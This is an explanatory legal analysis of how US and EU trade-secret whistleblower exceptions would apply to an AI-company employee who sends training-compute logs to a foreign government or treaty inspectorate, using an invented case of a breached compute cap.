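# Trade-secret whistleblower exceptions and disclosures to foreign governments or treaty bodies

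## The two laws and the disclosure they might protect

Trade-secret law allows a business to sue people who take, use or pass on its confidential information without permission. In 2016 the United States and the European Union each reformed that law and included an exception for people who disclose secrets to expose wrongdoing. The clearest use of either exception is an employee's report to a regulator at home. A disclosure to a foreign government or a treaty body (an organisation created by an international agreement, such as a secretariat or inspectorate) is a harder case. That case could arise in practice if states ever agree to limit the training of AI models, because the evidence of a breach would probably be in a private company's files and the company's own staff would be best placed to understand it.

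### What a trade secret is, and why companies sue

Roughly, a trade secret is information that outsiders do not generally know, that has value because it is secret, and that its holder takes reasonable steps to protect. The *Guide to Trade Secrets and Innovation*, published by the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, gives everyday examples such as the soup recipe on which a street-food start-up has built its business, or a garage's technique for washing and polishing cars. Source code and customer data can also qualify, as can a record of failed experiments, because a competitor who sees it can avoid repeating them.

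No office registers trade secrets, and protection lasts for as long as the information stays secret and valuable. It is weaker than a patent in one respect, because a rival who works out the same information independently may use it. The law forbids misappropriation, which means unlawfully acquiring, using or disclosing the secret without permission. Breaking a confidentiality agreement is the standard example. A third party who acquires the information can also be liable if it knew of the breach, or was grossly negligent in failing to know. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property requires all members to offer at least this much protection, so an employee who sends files abroad will seldom be sending them to a country without such a law.

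Companies have good reason to go to court quickly over a leak. Once the information becomes generally known in the industry, trade-secret protection ends and a court cannot restore it. An early order against further disclosure may be worth more than damages later. A company that does not act on leaks may also find it harder to show in a future case that it took reasonable steps to keep its secrets.

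The main argument for an exception is that all this works equally well for a company hiding wrongdoing. A record of unlawful conduct may be confidential, valuable and well guarded, and the threat of a lawsuit can silence an employee even if the company would lose. In its summary of the EU law, the European Parliament stated that measures to protect trade secrets should not restrict whistleblowing.

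*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) discusses an open letter that 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed in June 2024. The signatories complained that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". They also said that ordinary whistleblower laws gave them little help, because those laws protect reports of illegal conduct and many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. A treaty limit might bring reports of such risks under those laws, at least where a country has written the limit into its own law.

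### Two rules from 2016

The American exception ("the US immunity") is at 18 U.S.C. § 1833(b), two sections after the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* offence. Congress added it through the Defend Trade Secrets Act, which also gave companies a federal civil claim for misappropriation. Its wording matches an amendment that Senators Patrick Leahy and Chuck Grassley put before the Senate Judiciary Committee. The immunity protects individuals from criminal and civil liability under any federal or state trade-secret law when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local government official or to an attorney, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It also covers documents filed under seal in a lawsuit or other proceeding. The statute does not list foreign governments or international organisations among the permitted recipients.

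The European exception is Article 5 of *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), usually called the Trade Secrets Directive. Member states had until 9 June 2018 to transpose the directive, which means achieving its required results through their own legislation. Under Article 5, national courts must dismiss a trade-secret claim in four situations. The one closest to whistleblowing is a disclosure "for revealing misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity", provided that the person acted to protect the general public interest. The other three concern freedom of expression, workers' disclosures to their representatives, and other legitimate interests recognised by EU or national law. The European Commission had paid little attention to whistleblowers in its original proposal, and the Parliament pressed for the broader exceptions that went into the agreed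 draft of December 2015.

The main difference is that the US immunity lists permitted recipients, while Article 5's clause on wrongdoing does not. An American court could therefore settle a case about a treaty inspectorate by checking whether the inspectorate is on the list. A European court would have to consider what the employee revealed and for what purpose, and the recipient's identity would matter, if at all, as evidence on those points. Article 5 therefore looks more promising for a disclosure abroad, but the outcome is harder to predict than under the US list because an employee cannot be sure beforehand how a judge will describe the purpose.

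### Why an agreement on AI might depend on employees

A state that limits its own AI developers will want to know that its rivals are doing the same. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides that problem into two parts. Inspectors must check that a party's declared computing work took place as described, and that there is no undeclared work in known or hidden data centres. The report sets out six largely independent ways of doing this. One relies on security features inside the chips. Two use devices that inspectors attach nearby, either to intercept the data passing between chips or to measure quantities such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work.

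The technical methods could eventually give more exact answers, but Baker and colleagues judge that a determined state could probably get round them until much more research is done. Whistleblower programmes need no new hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise rates whistleblowing and staff interviews as highly feasible, with less than a year of preparation. Its proposed whistleblower programme includes asylum guarantees and reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance. These protections imply that employees may have reason to fear their own government.

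The other attraction of relying on whistleblowers is that training a large model takes many people, any of whom might report a violation. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors that developers had publicly credited: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. These counts probably leave out data-centre technicians and suppliers' staff, who might also notice a violation.

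Whistleblowers may not expose a company or state that intends to cheat, because it can confine the work to a small, carefully vetted and closely watched group, and automation may reduce the number of people needed. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes unclear for this sort of reason. They also have in mind a formal programme, run with the inspected party's cooperation, in which employees may see some of their employer's declarations, meet inspectors regularly, and report on narrow questions without going public. An employee who copies files and sends them abroad on their own initiative is much more exposed, and trade-secret law matters a great deal in that case.

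The problem is hypothetical for now, because as of December 2026 no binding treaty limiting AI development appears to be in force. But diplomacy on the subject has picked up. In September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026). That same month, world leaders at the United Nations called for pacing and coordination. Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, welcomed the calls in a *Statement* (2026) but said the urgency of the situation required practical solutions.

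The two largest AI powers remained far apart at the November summit in Shenzhen. President Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while President Xi called for AI to stay under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That commitment covers how armed forces use AI and does not restrict the training of models.

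The lawyers Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that states can impose stricter rules on frontier development in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audit. If a treaty of that kind came into force, employees would hold some of the evidence from the first day, whether or not its drafters had considered them.

### An invented case

Suppose a treaty caps any single training run at 10²⁶ operations. A training run adjusts a model's internal numbers using a large body of data, and an operation is one basic calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication. An AI company declares that its latest run used 8 × 10²⁵ operations, 80% of the cap. The treaty has an inspectorate but no clause protecting employees who contact it.

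One employee has seen the declaration and also holds compute records, the logs and inventories that show how many chips ran, for how long and for what job. According to the logs, the run used 50,000 chips for 90 days at 40% utilisation, meaning the chips achieved 40% of their theoretical maximum. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second at full speed, but no cluster reaches full speed in practice because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another.

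The sum has two steps. The cluster's effective speed was

50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 = 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second.

Ninety days contain 7,776,000 seconds, so the total was

2 × 10¹⁹ × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.56 × 10²⁶ operations,

or about 1.6 × 10²⁶. That is more than half as much again as the treaty allows and nearly twice what the company declared. At this speed the run would have reached the declared figure on day 47 and crossed the cap on day 58.

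Utilisation is the weak point in the calculation. The same chips running for the same 90 days would match the declared total at about 21% utilisation, and would stay under the cap at anything below about 26%. An inspectorate that knew only the number of chips and the dates could not tell a breach from an inefficient but lawful run. The company might also reply that the logs cover two separate legal runs of about 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations each. To rebut that, the employee would need to show that the chips were all working on one model, which means disclosing something about how the company designed the run.

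So the evidence of the breach and the commercially valuable information largely coincide:

| What the logs show | Use in proving the breach | What a competitor could learn |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 chips | Needed for the sum | The size of the cluster, and roughly what it cost |
| 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip | Needed for the sum | Little, if the chip's maker publishes the figure |
| 40% utilisation | Needed for the sum, and the likeliest point of dispute | How efficiently the company trains its models |
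| 90 days of work | Needed for the sum | How quickly the company can produce a new model |
| Job names and the division of work between chips | Shows that this was a single run | The design of the run |
| Crashes, restarts and abandoned settings | Little or none | Which approaches failed |

The employee could leave out the last row with almost no loss to the case, but the case would fail without the utilisation figure. Even a careful, well-meaning employee would therefore have to disclose some of what the company most wants to protect, and could easily disclose far more by copying a whole folder of logs instead of the few relevant entries.

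### The order of the questions

A lawyer advising this employee, or a judge hearing the company's claim, would take four questions in turn.

1. **Are the logs a trade secret?** If they are not, the trade-secret claim fails and the employee needs no exception to it, although a confidentiality agreement may still apply. The answer may differ from one entry to the next.
2. **Whose law applies?** An employee in Dublin who works for a Californian company and emails its logs to an inspectorate in Geneva has given three legal systems some connection to the act. The US immunity is a defence to American trade-secret claims, and Article 5 works through the national law of EU member states, so protection under one does not carry over to the other.
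3. **Does an exception cover both the act and the recipient?** An employee might have an excellent reason to report and still choose a recipient outside the American list. In Europe, the dispute is more likely to be about whether the company's conduct counts as wrongdoing and whether the employee acted in the public interest.
4. **What liability remains?** Each exception deals with trade-secret claims, and an employee may face others, for example over how they obtained the files. Where the US immunity does not apply, there is also the crime of economic espionage. It carries up to 15 years in prison and can reach a person who sends out a trade secret without authorisation, knowing that this will benefit a foreign government.

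## Whether the records are trade secrets and whose law applies

A lawyer defending the employee in the invented case would probably begin by arguing that the logs are not trade secrets. That argument could succeed for some entries, but probably not for everything an inspectorate would need.

### The definitions

The European Union took its definition of a trade secret almost word for word from Article 39(2) of the TRIPS Agreement, the World Trade Organization's treaty on intellectual property. The U.S. Code uses different wording for the same three elements.

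| | United States: 18 U.S.C. § 1839(3) | EU: Article 2(1) of the Directive | TRIPS: Article 39(2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | People who could profit from the information do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means | People who normally deal with such information do not generally know it or have ready access to it, as a whole or in its exact arrangement | Same as the EU |
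| Value | The secrecy gives it independent economic value, actual or potential | It has commercial value because it is secret | Same as the EU |
| Protection | The owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret | The person lawfully in control has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret | Same as the EU |
| Use in court | A company can rely on it directly | A company relies on the national law that transposes it | It binds states, which must provide the protection in their own law |

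Until 2016, the American test depended on what "the public" knew. Congress then replaced "the public" with people who could profit from the information. A training technique that every large AI company already uses is therefore not a trade secret, even if nobody outside the industry has heard of it.

The Directive's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before its articles) describe commercial value broadly, which favors companies. Information has commercial value if its unlawful disclosure would probably harm the holder's finances, strategic position or ability to compete. But the recitals exclude trivial information and the experience and skills that employees gain in their normal work.

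An employee can misappropriate a secret that the company willingly shared with them. Under § 1839(5), disclosing it without consent is enough if the employee knows, or has reason to know, that they learned it under a duty of secrecy. Article 4 of the Directive likewise makes it unlawful to disclose a secret in breach of a confidentiality agreement. An employee who leaves the files behind and describes them from memory may still misappropriate a secret. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in California and other western states, includes memorised facts among the things that may be trade secrets.

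### Applying the tests to four records

The employee might consider sending the total compute for the run, the chip inventory, the run configuration (its settings and how work is divided between chips) and the list of training data. The result of applying the three elements is not the same for all four records.

| Record | Secrecy | Value from secrecy | Reasonable protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute | Secret unless the company publishes it or outsiders can estimate it closely | Some, because rivals could work out roughly what the model cost | Doubtful if the figure appears in messages to all staff |
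| Chip inventory | The rough total may be easy to find, but the split between sites and jobs probably is not | Some, because it shows how much spare capacity the company has | Depends partly on confidentiality terms with suppliers and landlords |
| Run configuration | Almost certainly secret | High, because it could save a rival months of experiments | Easy to show if only the training team has access |
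| Training-data list | Many sources may be public, but the selection and proportions probably are not | High, for the same reason | Depends partly on terms with data suppliers and contractors |

The company would argue hardest over the run configuration and the data list. *Trade Secret Protection in the European Union* (Dubey, 2026) explains that a combination can qualify as a trade secret even if each of its parts is public, so a list of public websites could qualify. A rival would want to know which sites the company chose, what it threw away and how much weight it gave to the rest.

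The employee's best chance may be that the company failed to protect the records properly. German courts are especially strict about this, according to Dubey. They expect a company to prove how it protected the particular information in dispute, for example through encryption or by limiting access to people who needed it, and they often dismiss claims without this proof. A utilisation figure on a dashboard that thousands of staff and contractors can open might not qualify as a trade secret in Germany, though it might in a more lenient member state.

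AI companies already sue over this sort of information. In Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*, lawyers said that firms are turning to such suits because they compete fiercely for engineers and have few other legal protections for AI technology. When xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, it alleged that OpenAI had recruited its staff to obtain its source code and its methods for launching data centres quickly. A federal judge dismissed the case in June 2026 because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the information, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. Because that reason concerns OpenAI's conduct, it gives an employee no grounds to think that source code or data-centre methods fall outside the definition of a trade secret.

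### Publication duties and outside estimates

Information stops being a trade secret once a company publishes it, and the Directive does not affect laws that require publication in the public interest. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. If the summary omits the exact proportions of that content and the rules used to filter it, those details stay secret. Companies may resist publishing even a summary. In December 2025, xAI challenged a California law requiring dataset summaries, arguing that it would force the company to give up trade secrets.

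A figure reported to a regulator in confidence can remain a trade secret. The AI Act also requires developers to record their training compute in documents for the authorities, but competitors do not see those documents. In the invented case, if the treaty inspectorate published the false total that the company declared, that would not reveal the real one.

Outside estimates can also weaken a trade-secret claim. Researchers may be able to judge the size of a cluster from satellite pictures, electricity supply and chip sales, and § 1839(6) treats independent derivation as a lawful way to learn a secret. But such estimates defeat the claim only if they make the information "readily" ascertainable. An outsider who knew the number of chips and the dates, but could only place utilisation between 20% and 50%, would estimate the run at 0.8 to 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations. That range includes both lawful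 and unlawful totals, so the company could still argue that nobody outside knows whether the run was lawful. It would have more trouble claiming the approximate number of chips as a secret if a supplier had announced the order.

### Whether evidence of wrongdoing can be a trade secret

Keeping total compute secret is valuable to this company partly because it hides a breach of the treaty, and it isn't obvious that the law should count that as commercial value.

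The American definition favours the company here. Buccafusco, Masur and Varadarajan (2025) argue in *Trade Secrecy's Information Paradox* that its elements establish only that a firm values information enough to keep it secret. A firm may place a high value on keeping evidence of its own wrongdoing secret. They doubt that courts could easily filter out the harmful secrets. In their example, a music service's algorithm may simply match songs to listeners' moods, or it may be a way of paying musicians less. Nobody can tell which without examining the algorithm, and a public examination would destroy the secret.

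The compute logs raise the same difficulty because only the design of the run shows whether the company carried out one unlawful run or two lawful ones. A judge or an agency could examine the logs in confidence without destroying the secret, but Buccafusco and colleagues think judges and agencies often lack the resources to do this well. A specialist inspectorate might have those resources. That is a reason for a treaty to give it access, but it does not change the definition of a trade secret.

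The wording of the two exceptions also suggests that evidence of wrongdoing can be a trade secret, because both cover disclosing a "trade secret". Congress and the EU would have had little need for these rules if such evidence could never qualify. The employee's lawyer could reply that the exceptions would still matter where a suspicion turned out to be wrong, or where the evidence was mixed with information the company was entitled to protect. The utilisation figure is an example of such a mixture.

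The employee has more arguments available in Europe. Recital 14 of the Directive describes the definition of a trade secret as covering information that the holder has a legitimate interest in keeping confidential and can legitimately expect to remain confidential. A company that had to declare its true compute to an inspectorate could hardly expect to keep the number from that inspectorate. Recital 20 adds that trade-secret protection should not extend to disclosures that serve the public interest by revealing directly relevant misconduct. But recitals only help courts interpret the articles and cannot override them, and Article 2(1), which defines trade secrets, does not require a legitimate interest.

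Germany put that requirement into its trade-secrets act, in force since April 2019. Information qualifies as a trade secret under the act only if there is a legitimate interest in keeping it secret. An employee in a German court could therefore argue that no company has a legitimate interest in hiding a treaty breach, and might win without relying on Article 5.

Critics object that the extra requirement conflicts with the Directive because it excludes some information that EU law protects. Dubey supports the objection by placing the definition among the provisions from which member states may not depart, but the Directive's list of those provisions does not include Article 2, which contains the definition. The objection holds anyway, because Article 4 entitles every holder of a trade secret to legal remedies, and member states may give holders more protection than the Directive requires but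 not less. A company whose information met the three EU elements but failed the German one would get no remedy.

Germany can best defend its requirement of a legitimate interest by citing recital 14 and arguing that the three elements already imply one. None of the Court of Justice rulings that Dubey reviews settles the point, so a German judge might apply the requirement as written, interpret it narrowly or refer the question to the Court of Justice.

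Even a judge who applied it in full would probably treat only part of the logs as trade secrets. The company has no obvious legitimate interest in hiding an unlawful total, but it has a strong interest in keeping rivals from learning how it arranges work across 50,000 chips. An employee would be wise to assume that at least the run configuration is a trade secret in every country involved.

### When American law applies abroad

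Under § 1837 of the U.S. Code, the American rules apply to conduct abroad if the offender is a US citizen, a permanent resident or an organisation formed under American law, or if someone committed "an act in furtherance of the offense" in the United States. Congress wrote the section in 1996 for the crimes of economic espionage and trade-secret theft. According to the Department of Justice's *1140. Extraterritoriality*, an archived guide for prosecutors, Congress wanted to overcome the courts' usual presumption that American criminal laws don't apply abroad, while still requiring some connection with the country.

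Congress added the civil claim twenty years later, and it was unclear whether § 1837 covered it too. In *Motorola v. Hytera*, the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit held in July 2024 that it did. Hytera had struggled to develop digital two-way radios and hired three Motorola engineers, who downloaded thousands of documents before they left Motorola. Hytera then sold radios that worked just like Motorola's, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Motorola Solutions, Inc. v. Hytera Communications Corporation Ltd* (2024).

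Hytera argued that the word "offense" limited § 1837 to crimes. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2024), the court relied instead on the section's opening words, "This chapter". Congress had added the civil claim to that chapter in 2016 without changing those words. The court then found that Hytera's use of the radios at an American trade show was an act in furtherance of the offence. Mintz's *Trade Secret Thieves Beware* (2024) quotes the court's conclusion that, once there was such an act, Motorola could recover for all the harm the offence had caused, "wherever in the world the rest of the underlying conduct occurred".

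This rule is very broad. Clifner (2025), in *Hyter-ritoriality*, warns that a single email or phone call touching the United States could bring a person's worldwide conduct under American law. Clifner would limit "offense" to the improper acquisition of a secret, so that conduct abroad would count only if some act towards that acquisition took place in the United States. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *More Thoughts on the Seventh Circuit's Motorola Decision* (2024) also criticises the ruling as inconsistent with the Supreme Court's concerns about applying American law abroad. However, a post on LexBlog points out that most district courts to consider the question had agreed that the civil claim extends overseas. No other federal appeals court had ruled on it by then.

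If the employee in Dublin is an American citizen or permanent resident, § 1837 applies wherever they copy or send the files. For an Irish citizen, the company would have to point to an act in the United States. Downloading the logs from a server in California or sending them through an American email service might be enough.

Clifner's reading could help the Irish employee. If the company gave them permission to see the logs, they arguably acquired nothing improperly, and the only possible wrong was the later disclosure from Dublin. A California court could accept that argument, because the Seventh Circuit's decisions bind only federal courts in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. But the employee would be relying on a reading that the only appeals court to consider the point has rejected.

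Even if the statute covers the conduct under section 1837, the company would also have to show that an American court has jurisdiction over a defendant who lives in Ireland. A clause in the employment contract accepting the jurisdiction of Californian courts would make that much easier.

### Which law a European court would choose

Recital 37 of the Trade Secrets Directive leaves the question of which country's law governs a cross-border leak to general EU legislation. The Rome II Regulation of 2007 covers non-contractual claims, while a separate regulation, Rome I, covers contractual claims such as breach of the confidentiality agreement. Rome II has different rules for different kinds of wrong, and Dubey explains that it is unsettled which kind includes the misuse of a trade secret.

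| How the court classifies the claim | Rule in Rome II | Likely result for an email from Dublin to Geneva |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual property | Article 8: the law of the country for which the company seeks protection | Irish law for what happened in Ireland, Swiss law for what happened in Switzerland |
| Unfair competition | Article 6: the law of the affected market, or the general rule in Article 4 if only one competitor is affected | Probably Article 4, because an inspectorate does not compete with anyone |
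| Neither | Article 4: the law of the country where the damage occurs, with exceptions | Possibly American law, if a Californian company suffers its loss at home |

Trade secrets can reasonably be classified under either intellectual property or unfair competition. TRIPS covers undisclosed information alongside patents and copyright, and Italy includes trade secrets in its industrial property code. Yet Article 39 of TRIPS bases the protection on rules against unfair competition, and the Directive does not give companies the kind of exclusive right over their secrets that a patent confers.

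The exceptions in Article 4 may matter more to an employee than the classification does. If the company suing and the employee are both based in Ireland, Irish law applies even if the damage occurs elsewhere. A court may also apply Irish law if the case is manifestly more closely connected with Ireland, for instance through an employment contract there. These exceptions would probably help an employee of an Irish subsidiary, but they are less certain to help if the Californian parent owns the secrets and sues in its own name.

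A contract clause choosing Californian law should not settle in advance which law governs the non-contractual claim. Articles 6 and 8 both rule out such a choice, although Dubey writes that only Article 8 does. Under Article 4, an agreement made before the dispute counts only if all the parties were engaged in commercial activity, and an employee normally isn't.

The choice of law could determine whether the European exception applies. If an Irish court decided that American law governed the claim, the employee could not simply invoke the Irish version of Article 5. They would have to argue that punishing the disclosure would be manifestly incompatible with Irish public policy, which is much harder.

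### One disclosure, two lawsuits

These rules don't require the company to pick a single country, so it could sue over the same email under American law in California and under Irish law in Dublin. The Irish judge might dismiss the case because the employee revealed wrongdoing in the public interest. That would not end the American claim, because Article 5 blocks only the remedies that the Directive provides, and the American statute has no clause that adopts foreign exceptions. The US immunity would not defeat the Irish claim either.

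Litigation in two countries can create conflicts. Hytera was also litigating in China, and the American trial court held it in contempt for violating an order not to pursue litigation there. IP Update's *Back in the USA* (2024) reports that the Seventh Circuit suspended the sanctions in April 2024 after finding that Hytera had done all it could to withdraw from the Chinese case. Hytera could afford lawyers in both countries, but an employee may not be able to. An employee with a US passport, or with files from a US server, may need a defence under American law even if they have a strong one under European law.

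## The conditions of the US immunity

That employee's defence under US law is the immunity in 18 U.S.C. § 1833(b). It sets separate conditions for confidential reports, sealed court filings and lawsuits over retaliation. An employee who does not meet a condition is not protected, however serious the wrongdoing.

### From the 1996 exception to the 2016 immunity

Congress wrote its first reporting exception in 1996, when it made trade-secret theft a federal crime. The original wording, given in a note in the U.S. Code, let people report a suspected violation of law to a federal, state or local body with lawful authority over that violation. But the exception applied only to the federal criminal provisions, so a company could still sue under state law. It also did not cover disclosures to lawyers, so an employee who took confidential papers to a lawyer to ask whether they showed a crime could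 not rely on it.

Judges partly filled these gaps by recognising a privilege to disclose trade secrets in the public interest. Peter Menell, a law professor at Berkeley, called the test for this privilege "murky" in *Deterring Corporate Fraud from the Inside*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. The test depended on the nature of the information, the purpose of the disclosure and how the employee had obtained the material. Few employees knew about the privilege. Those who did would probably have needed a lawyer to predict whether it would protect them, and consulting one could expose them further.

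Menell proposed an exception for sealed disclosure to "trusted intermediaries", people who already have a duty to keep secrets. The federal government holds its staff strictly accountable for releasing trade secrets without authorisation. Lawyers must protect their clients' confidences and routinely handle sensitive commercial papers. If an employee tells only these people, competitors learn nothing and the information remains a trade secret. The state can then investigate a possible crime with little harm to a company that turns out to be innocent.

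The argument depends on the intermediary being trustworthy. *Tailoring a Public Policy Exception to Trade Secret Protection* (Menell, 2017) lists untrustworthy intermediaries among the scheme's limitations. An employee who believes that the government is helping the company evade a treaty faces this problem. The employee can still go to an attorney, but the attorney then has no obvious recipient for the records.

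Congressional staff working on the Defend Trade Secrets Act noticed an early draft of Menell's article and contacted him. This led to an amendment by Leahy and Grassley, which the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously backed in January 2016. The amendment replaced the 1996 exception with the present immunity, which added disclosures to attorneys and covers civil as well as criminal liability under both state and federal trade-secret law. It also dropped the requirement that the government body have authority over the violation, so an employee who picks the wrong American agency should not lose the immunity for that reason.

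Section 1838 of the same chapter generally leaves other trade-secret remedies in place. The senators ended their amendment with a technical clause that made this section subject to the immunity, so a company cannot get around the immunity by suing under state law.

### Who may disclose, and to whom

The immunity protects "an individual", who need not be the company's employee. It can therefore cover a contractor, or a data-centre technician who works for a supplier. On the ordinary meaning of "individual", it does not cover a union or campaign group that passes on records in its own name.

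The fullest judicial reading of the text is in *FirstEnergy Corp. et al v. Pircio* (2021), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio. In 2020, a corruption case against the Speaker of the Ohio House implicated a former subsidiary of FirstEnergy. Michael Pircio worked for Clearsulting, a consultancy that helped FirstEnergy comply with financial-reporting law. The two companies alleged that Pircio downloaded 57 confidential FirstEnergy files after Clearsulting fired him. He gave the files to a lawyer, who passed them to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets. The companies sued, and Judge Philip Calabrese dismissed both the federal and the Ohio trade-secret claims.

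Pircio's case illustrates the phrase "either directly or indirectly". He did not have to approach the SEC himself, because the immunity covered his disclosure to the lawyer and, through the lawyer, to officials. The phrase could also cover someone who sends records through a colleague, but the disclosure must be "in confidence", and a colleague has no professional duty to keep quiet. An employee who sent files to an agency through a journalist would almost certainly fall outside the immunity if the journalist also published them. All the officials on the list are American, and reading it to include foreign officials would take a separate argument.

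The statute does not define "in confidence". In *1-800 Remodel v. Bodor* (2018), an employee had complained to a state agency using her employer's confidential information. A California federal court refused to dismiss the company's trade-secret claim, partly because it could not tell whether she had complained in confidence. An employee can reduce this risk by using a non-public channel, marking the records as confidential and keeping a copy of the covering letter.

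The wording does not require the attorney to have filed anything or even to have agreed to take a case. The main immunity requires only "an attorney", whereas the rule on retaliation suits refers to "the attorney of the individual". Sending logs to a lawyer picked from a directory would still be unwise, because a lawyer who has agreed to advise the employee has a much clearer duty of confidence, and that duty was Menell's reason for including lawyers.

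### "Solely for the purpose"

An employee must make the disclosure "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating" the suspected violation. FirstEnergy and Clearsulting argued that Pircio might have had other motives, which discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence, might reveal. Judge Calabrese called this speculation. The companies had not alleged that the files went to anyone except the lawyer and the government, so mixed motives made no difference.

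On this reading, a judge looks at where the files went and doesn't ask whether the employee also felt resentful. This is generous to employees, but it makes better sense of the Act. Menell designed the exception partly to support schemes that pay whistleblowers a share of the money the government recovers. If hoping for a reward defeated the immunity, many of the people Congress had in mind could not use it. Another judge might still object that "solely" describes the purpose, not the recipients.

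Courts have been stricter about the quantity of documents. WilmerHale's *2024 Trade Secret Update* (2024) describes two such rulings. In *Argos v. Young* (2019), a federal court in Georgia would not extend the immunity to documents unrelated to the product-liability allegations in the case. In *Thermo Fisher v. Arthur* (2023), a Missouri court held that an employee could not claim immunity for keeping thousands of documents when arguably only a fraction related to the alleged violations.

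These rulings bring back a difficulty that Menell thought Congress had removed. Before 2016, some courts expected employees to show that they had passed on only relevant information, which is hard to judge without legal training. The word "solely" gives the rulings some support, because handing over an irrelevant file does nothing to report a violation. But an employee may need a lawyer to find out which files are relevant, so courts have reason to be more tolerant when the employee has shared the files only with the lawyer.

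The employee in the invented case has another reason to leave out the log entries on crashes and abandoned settings, because the company could use them to argue that reporting was not the employee's only purpose.

The immunity also covers only the disclosure of a trade secret, not other uses of it. *Sorensen v. Polukoff* (2020) concerned confidential material that had gone to lawyers and to the Department of Justice as evidence of suspected health-care fraud. The plaintiffs alleged that the defendants had also used it to attract patients and encourage malpractice claims. The court in Utah protected the report to the government but not the other uses. Similarly, an employee who properly reports the compute logs would have no immunity for then taking them to a rival AI company.

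### "A suspected violation of law"

The violation does not have to be a major one. In *Christian v. Lannett* (2018), Wendy Christian sued her former employer, Lannett, for gender and disability discrimination. She had kept company documents, and during the lawsuit she gave her lawyers more than 22,000 pages of them, some allegedly containing trade secrets. Lannett counterclaimed for misappropriation. A federal judge in Pennsylvania dismissed the counterclaim under the immunity, apparently the first such dismissal, according to *Defend Trade Secrets Act First Claim Tossed Based on Whistleblower Immunity* (2018).

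Foley & Lardner's *Defend Trade Secrets Act Immunization for Whistleblowers* notes that Christian was not exposing fraud against the government or investors, and takes the ruling as a sign that courts may apply the immunity broadly. That may read too much into the ruling, because Christian handed over the documents under a court's discovery order, and a company has little ground to object to such a disclosure. For this reason, Judge Calabrese thought the case offered no real guidance on the immunity.

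The immunity covers reports of a "suspected" violation, so the employee doesn't have to be right. If the disclosed logs turn out to cover two lawful training runs, the disclosure could still qualify. The statute does not expressly require the suspicion to be reasonable, but a judge who found it absurd would probably doubt that reporting was the real purpose.

The immunity requires a suspected violation of law. Suppose a company's internal tests show that its new model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and no law forbids the company to release it. An employee who sends the test results to a federal official is reporting a danger but not a suspected violation, and so has no immunity. This is true even if the official welcomes the information.

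Other American statutes protect more kinds of reports. The Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers federal employees, protects reports of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" as well as reports of illegality. Section 1833(b) has no similar clause, and a court is unlikely to add one. The 2024 open letter criticized the same gap in ordinary whistleblower laws.

The word "suspected" plainly covers an employee who is unsure of the facts, but it may not cover one who knows all the facts and wrongly believes that the conduct is illegal. A lawyer should therefore try to identify which law the conduct would violate before any records leave the company.

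This step is harder when the cap comes from a treaty. Treaties bind states, so a company that exceeds the cap may have broken no law unless the treaty applies directly in American courts or Congress has enacted the cap. The employee in the invented case might do better to rely on the declaration. If the company knowingly gave the same false total to a federal agency, it may have committed the crime of making a false statement, and if it gave that total to investors, it may have broken securities law. The employee could report the falsehood, using the same logs as proof, without having to show that the cap itself binds the company.

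### Sealed filings and retaliation suits

Section 1833(b)(1)(B) separately protects disclosure in a complaint or other document filed in "a lawsuit or other proceeding", if the filing is made under seal. A seal keeps the document out of the public court record. This part of the statute does not contain the words "in confidence" and "solely", so the company has fewer grounds to contest the immunity. IPWatchdog's *Seven Steps to Address Trade Secret Misappropriation by Whistleblowers*, which advises companies, notes that an unsealed filing gives the owner a strong argument that the immunity does not apply.

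Filing under seal fits the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over money obtained from it by fraud. The person files the complaint under seal, and the company does not receive a copy while the government investigates. An employee of an AI company could use this route only if the company's false compute figures had helped it obtain public money, for instance under a federal contract.

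Paragraph (2) allows an employee who sues an employer for retaliating against them for reporting to disclose the trade secret to their own attorney and use it in the proceeding. The employee must file any document containing the secret under seal and may not otherwise disclose the secret without a court order. If the company fires the employee after a report to a federal agency and blames poor performance, the employee could use the logs to show that the report was serious and that the company had a reason to retaliate. The paragraph does not create a right to sue for retaliation, so that right must come from another law.

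### An immunity from suit or a defence to prove

The immunity protects an employee much less if establishing it takes two years of litigation. The dispute over this began with the first reported decision, *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), from the federal district court in Massachusetts.

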